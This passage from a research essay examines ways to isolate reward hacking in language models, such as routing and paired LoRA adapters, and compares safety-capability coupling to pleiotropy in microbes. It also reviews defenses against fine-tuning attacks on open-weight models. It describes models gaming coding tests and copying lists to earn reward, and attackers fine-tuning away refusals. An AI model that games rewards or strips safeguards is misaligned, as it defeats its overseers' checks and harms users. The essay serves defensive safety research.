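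The researcher then tested how well steering directions recognized hacking in answers the model had written itself. The score ran from 0 to 1 and gave extra weight to avoiding false alarms. No direction built from the example pairs scored above 0.5, and the vampire direction scored 0.37. A direction fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69, so a single direction may be too simple to recognize this kind of hacking reliably.

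The next attempt dropped routing. The researcher started two LoRA adapters in opposite directions, one toward cheating and one toward honest solutions, and let both learn from every answer. The researcher hoped that absorption would concentrate hacking in the adapter that started closer to it. The model's hacking rate fell from 0.529 with both adapters on to 0.195 with the cheating adapter removed, a drop of 63 percent.

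The control makes this result less convincing. When the researcher reversed the starting directions, the final model hacked at nearly the same rate, 0.22. The evaluation used 32 prompts, so the standard error of each rate could be as large as 7 percentage points. Much of the drop may have come from deleting half of the trained weights, whatever they contained. The models also solved few problems, 17 percent with the intended starting directions and 15 percent with the reversed ones. The runs lasted only 30 steps on a single graphics card.

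The choice of LoRA may have made separation harder. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviors less well than added neurons did, and they offer an explanation. Two LoRA adapters both add to the same weight matrix W, which becomes W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each adapter could make any change to the matrix, their gradients would be identical:

∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂.

Every unlabeled example would then change both adapters in the same way, whatever their initial weights. Real LoRA adapters can make only a limited range of changes, so their gradients differ somewhat, but the adapters may still become similar. Added neurons avoid this because each adapter computes its output separately.

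### Removing bad behavior and producing good behavior

Reward hacking in code is a fairly easy disposition to label because a developer can run the real tests. Honesty is harder to label. *Selective modularity* notes that a statement's honesty depends partly on what the model believes, so a label based on the text alone may be wrong. The agenda also expresses uncertainty about how to define a disposition as distinct from a capability, and about whether the distinction will help in designing better methods.

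One reader of the agenda asked how this research could make models better at doing good when it is hard to know what is good. Removing behavior that a classifier can recognize as bad does not do that. Someone suggested in reply that developers could control which parts of a model learn from feedback. For example, they could let feedback on mathematical research change only the part that represents mathematics, so that the model would learn less about its raters' biases. The same person suggested that a model unaware of its own situation might be unable to learn a general habit of seeking control, even if it sometimes earned reward by manipulating its environment. The reply cited no experiments for either idea.

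One of Ward and colleagues' small tasks supports the reader's concern. The model had to sort a list of numbers, but it could also earn reward by copying the list unsorted. In one version, it learned to copy the list on every kind of prompt. Routing could not help, because the model no longer produced sorted lists for the retained adapter to learn from. Penalties did slightly better because they made sorting more rewarding than copying. Ward and colleagues suggest that developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

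## Cooperation in slime molds and safety tied to capability

The last three sections described ways to put a hazard in a part that a developer can remove. A safeguard in a published model may need the opposite design, which ties it to abilities an attacker wants to keep. Similarly, in some microbes, a gene for cooperation also affects something the cell needs for itself. Biologists disagree about how well this protects cooperation.

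### An amoeba that pays for cheating

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, often called a slime mold, lives in soil and eats bacteria. When food runs out, tens or hundreds of thousands of single cells gather into a slug, which crawls to a suitable spot and turns into a fruiting body. About a fifth of the cells die to form its stalk. The others become spores at the top, where passing animals can carry them away.

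Cells from different strains sometimes join the same fruiting body. A strain that put fewer of its cells into the stalk would leave more spores, and the other strains would leave fewer. Biologists call such a strain a cheater.

Foster, Shaulsky and colleagues (2004), in *Pleiotropy as a mechanism to stabilize cooperation*, identified a gene, dimA, that puts one kind of cheater at a disadvantage. Cells need dimA to receive a chemical signal that starts turning them into stalk. Mutants without the gene ignore this signal, but when they shared a fruiting body with normal cells, they were largely missing from the spores too. They lost more spores this way than they gained by avoiding the stalk. Foster and colleagues proposed that such links between a gene's effects can keep cooperation stable.

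Linking cooperation to one other trait blocks only one way to cheat. In *Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum*, Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues describe a search that found 167 candidate cheater genes. Of 31 confirmed cheater mutants, 45 percent formed spores about as well as normal amoebas when grown alone. Mutants lacking one gene, chtB, produced nearly 60 percent of the spores in an equal mixture with normal cells and showed no obvious disadvantage. The disadvantages of a mutation can also depend on the surroundings, as mutants lacking a certain adhesion protein cheat successfully on laboratory agar but not on soil.

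### Losing one gene or the whole circuit

If losing a shared control harms a cheater so much, the cheater could instead lose only the cooperative trait. Mitri and Foster (2016) tested this in *Pleiotropy and the low cost of individual traits promote cooperation*, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. It secretes elastase, an enzyme that digests proteins outside the cell, so neighboring cells benefit too. The gene lasR controls 89 genes, including the one for elastase and others that the cell needs for its own metabolism.

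The researchers grew normal bacteria together with mutants that lacked either lasR or only the elastase gene. The lasR mutants consistently outgrew the normal bacteria, whether or not the food required elastase. The elastase mutants did no better than normal bacteria in either case, because making the enzyme takes so few resources that a cell gains almost nothing by stopping.

Losing lasR saves much more, but it harms the cell whenever it needs one of the private traits that lasR controls. The food in these experiments did not require those traits, so the lasR mutants were not harmed. Such mutants are also common in nature, including in the lungs of people with long-term cystic fibrosis, where the bacteria probably do not need the genes.

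Mitri and Foster conclude that elastase has two protections, since losing the whole circuit is risky and losing the enzyme alone brings little benefit. A language model lacks the second protection, because removing refusal while keeping everything else is exactly what an attacker wants. The penalty for removing refusal therefore has to provide all the protection.

### Whether the link can last

dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, argue that links between traits usually cannot stabilize cooperation, because the links can evolve too. In their model, N cells live together. A cooperating cell pays a cost c to make something worth b in total, which all N cells share equally. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the other cells are to share its genes than cells chosen at random. Cooperation spreads if

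r(N − 1)b/N − (c − b/N) > 0.

The first term is the benefit to relatives, and the bracket is the net cost to the cell. This is a version of Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for cooperation to evolve among relatives.

Suppose N = 10, r = 0.5 and b = c = 1. The left side is 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45, so cooperation dies out. If any cell that stops cooperating also loses a private trait worth 0.5, the total becomes 0.05 and cooperation survives. But if a mutation breaks the link, a cell can keep the private trait without cooperating, which gives it an advantage of 0.45. When dos Santos and colleagues let mutations make and break links in simulations, cooperation survived only where Hamilton's rule already favored it.

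An unbreakable link would stabilize cooperation, but it would protect harmful traits just as well. In the same example, it would preserve a trait that harms the cell by 0.1 and the group by 0.2, since the total would be −0.21 + 0.5 = 0.29. Similarly, tying a model's refusals to its abilities protects all of its refusals, including mistaken ones.

Dos Santos and colleagues cite an experiment in which *P. aeruginosa* broke such a link. The bacteria's regulation changed so that they stopped making a shared product but kept a private trait. The link in dimA may be harder to break, because a single gene seems to have both effects.

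They also suggest that stable cooperation may produce the links, rather than the other way around. Even where relatedness favors cooperation in the long run, mutation keeps producing new cheaters that temporarily damage their groups. A link reduces the damage because a successful cheater then needs two mutations, one to break the link and one to stop cooperating.

The amoebas fit this account fairly well. According to Medina and colleagues, average relatedness in wild fruiting bodies is between 0.86 and 0.975, so cooperation may not depend on dimA. In one experiment, researchers kept relatedness low in 24 laboratory populations. After about 290 cell divisions, the populations included many cheaters that could not form fruiting bodies by themselves, so whatever links the amoebas had between cooperation and other traits did not prevent cheating.

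### The case for links in long-lived groups

Queller (2019), in *Pleiotropy and synergistic cooperation*, replied that even a temporary link can matter if cooperation is more beneficial when it is common. Suppose cooperating lowers a cell's fitness by 1, but when two cooperators meet, each gains 4. Among unrelated cells, a cooperator meets another with probability p, so cooperation is beneficial if 4p > 1. A link could help cooperation spread until more than a quarter of the population cooperates, after which cooperation would no longer need the link.

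Bentley, Yates and colleagues (2022) object in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* that the groups in the 2018 simulations grew for only ten generations before the cells dispersed, which gave cheaters little time to do harm. In their newer model, a group grows from one cell to 200 and then keeps replacing its cells.

Without links between the two traits, cheaters made up a quarter of the group by about day 25. When half of the mutations that removed one trait also removed the other, cheaters reached that share by about day 40. When all of them did, cheaters did not reach it within 50 days. Groups with links therefore worked well for longer and founded more new groups, so selection favored the links. This remained true when mutations could break the links and when the links reduced fitness.

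Under some conditions, cooperation almost disappeared without links but survived with them. Links became important in groups that went through about 5,000 to 10,000 cell divisions, a small number for most animals. When relatedness was close to zero, neither links nor cooperation evolved. Bentley and colleagues consider cancer the best evidence for such links. In animals, some mutations that would make a cell multiply uncontrollably also cause it to die or stop dividing.

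Both sides agree that links slow the spread of cheaters within a group. They disagree about whether this matters over many generations. The answer seems to depend on how long groups last, how closely related the cells are and how easily the links break. Queller and Foster both worked on the original dimA study, so some of the idea's defenders also proposed it.

Evidence from living organisms has not settled the question. Scott (2022), in *Cooperation loci are more pleiotropic than private loci*, compared 41 cooperative genes with 274 private ones in the *P. aeruginosa* signaling system that includes lasR. The cooperative genes had more links to other functions on all three measures. In other groups of genes, cooperative and private genes differed on only one measure. Scott notes that the data cannot show whether these links protect cooperation or result from it.

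Cells can also enforce cooperation without such a link. In *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons*, Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues (2022) combined up to 20 amoeba strains, which reduced relatedness so far that their model predicted no stalk. The amoebas still built stalks, although weak ones. Future spore cells release substances that turn cells into stalk, and future stalk cells break those substances down. If too few cells start to become stalk, the substances build up and force other cells to switch. About 29 percent of cells in mixed groups showed signs of switching, compared with 4 percent in single-strain groups. Belcher and colleagues think this mechanism evolved to correct errors in development and enforces cooperation only as a side effect.

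### Models that fail when someone retrains them

Some defenses for published models try to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it on harmful examples. This penalty is like the one on dimA mutants. Spreading refusal over more directions adds no such penalty.

Tamper-resistant training, introduced in 2024, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that the safeguard survives them. A self-destructive model does not need its safeguard to survive, because a successful attack leaves the attacker with a model that no longer works well.

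The idea dates from 2023, when Henderson and colleagues looked for weights that would be easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks but hard to fine-tune for harmful ones. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) applies it to large language models with "gradient traps". A trap can work by making the gradients for harmful answers and general ability point in opposing directions. By the formula for side effects in the first section, each step that makes the model better at harmful answers then also reduces its general ability.

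*CTRAP* (2025) describes a related method that simulates an attack at each stage of training. It first calculates where one step of harmful fine-tuning would take the model's weights, θ:

θ′ = θ − α∇L_harm(θ),

where L_harm is the loss on harmful examples and α is the size of the step. In outline, the method then minimizes

L_keep(θ) + λC(θ′).

The first term keeps the released model working normally. C is low when the altered model repeats the same token whatever the prompt, and λ sets how much C counts. Training therefore favors weights that work well but stop working after one harmful step.

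This is another version of including a trial edit in the training loss. It also resembles the frozen-adapter experiments that linked a love of owls to bad financial advice, except that general failure replaces the love of owls.

The researchers then fine-tuned the protected model on three kinds of data and tracked its losses on separate test examples:

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful behavior | General ability |
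|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | Learned | Collapsed |
| Harmful and harmless mixed | Learned more slowly | Declined more gradually |
| Harmless only | Not learned | Stayed stable |

The last row matters because most people who download a model want to adapt it for ordinary purposes. The middle row shows that the penalty depends on the data mixture.

Later methods use other penalties or protect against other kinds of training. SDD aims to make the model's answers worse during harmful fine-tuning, and Token Buncher (2026) extends self-destruction to harmful reinforcement learning.

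### How the defenses have held up

Later testing has been discouraging. The title of *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states its main finding. *TamperBench* (2026) says the field has a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because studies use different attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker. It offers a common set of tests, which its developers used to evaluate 21 open models under nine kinds of tampering.

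Companies that publish models seldom report such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open model known to have been released with results from adversarial fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper, supports building safeguards into open models but calls the available methods "early-stage and technically demanding".

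People can also weaken a safeguard without meaning to. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. They compared standard models with versions from which they had first pruned weights involved in producing harmful answers. The scores below run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

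| Model | Standard version after fine-tuning | Pruned version after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.224 | 0.153 |

Harmless fine-tuning made the standard models substantially more harmful. Pruning, a form of removal, gave some protection here without making the model collapse. The benefit was much smaller in the largest model, and the test did not include deliberate attempts to restore the harmful behavior.

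A coupled safeguard would also have to handle such accidents. If ordinary fine-tuning triggered the collapse, the model would be useless to honest customers. Otherwise, their fine-tuning could still make the model less safe.

### Why attackers have an advantage over evolution

The bacteria that broke their link had to wait for suitable mutations, and each intermediate form had to survive. An attacker can choose the training data, calculate which way to change the weights, and accept a temporarily damaged model. The attacker needs to succeed only once, because other people can copy the result.

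Selection between groups also helps protect cooperation in Bentley and colleagues' model. Groups full of cheaters are more likely to die out, and groups with strong links replace them. No similar process removes a published AI model from the internet when someone has altered it and it harms people. So even if Bentley and colleagues are right about cells, their result gives little reason to expect that coupling safety to capability will protect AI models permanently.

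Coupling can still delay an attack or make it more expensive. That could be enough to stop someone with little money or expertise, or to give others time to prepare. A developer should judge the defense against the resources of a likely attacker. Surviving a short fine-tuning run does not prove that a safeguard is permanent.

### Correcting a coupled safeguard

The same coupling can interfere with a legitimate correction. Suppose a developer wants a model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses. The training examples would show the model answering questions it used to refuse, as harmful fine-tuning examples do. If both kinds move the weights in similar directions, the correction could trigger the collapse.

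The breeding example with two linked traits gives a rough idea of the cost. Let the gradients for the correction and for general ability each have length 1, with a dot product of −ρ. Training on the correction alone would then damage general ability at a rate of ρ. The developer can cancel that damage by also training on general data with weight ρ, but this partly undoes the correction. The correction then proceeds at

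1 − ρ²

times its normal speed. With ρ = 0.8 this is 36 percent, the same share of usable variation as in the breeding example. With ρ = 0.99 it is about 2 percent, so the correction would take roughly 50 times as long.

The calculation covers only small steps, and a trap may change the gradients as training continues. But the calculation applies to attackers as well as developers. A link strong enough to stop an attacker also makes the same change very difficult for everyone else, and a weak link adds little protection. An adaptation test like the one proposed in the section on simulated evolution could measure how difficult the change is for both groups, with and without the link.

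Unlike an attacker, the developer has a private copy of the model from before the coupling. The developer can correct a mistake in that copy, add the coupling again and release a new version. This avoids working against the coupling, but it requires another round of training and safety tests. Copies that people have already downloaded keep the mistake, and a hospital that depends on one may be unable to fix it.

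Coupling safety to capability makes little sense for a company that keeps its weights private and controls all fine-tuning. If a developer plans to publish a model and can isolate the hazardous knowledge in a module, removing that module before release is usually better than coupling, because someone who removes the remaining safeguards still doesn't get that knowledge.

The case for coupling safety to capability is strongest for a published model whose dangerous abilities overlap too much with useful ones to remove. Even then, coupling suits rules that are unlikely to change, such as refusing to help build a nerve agent, better than rules about drug doses, which developers may need to revise often. The coupling has to distinguish between the two kinds of rule, because if it treats every new answer to a medical question as an attack, it will also preserve the mistakes that nurses complain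 about.
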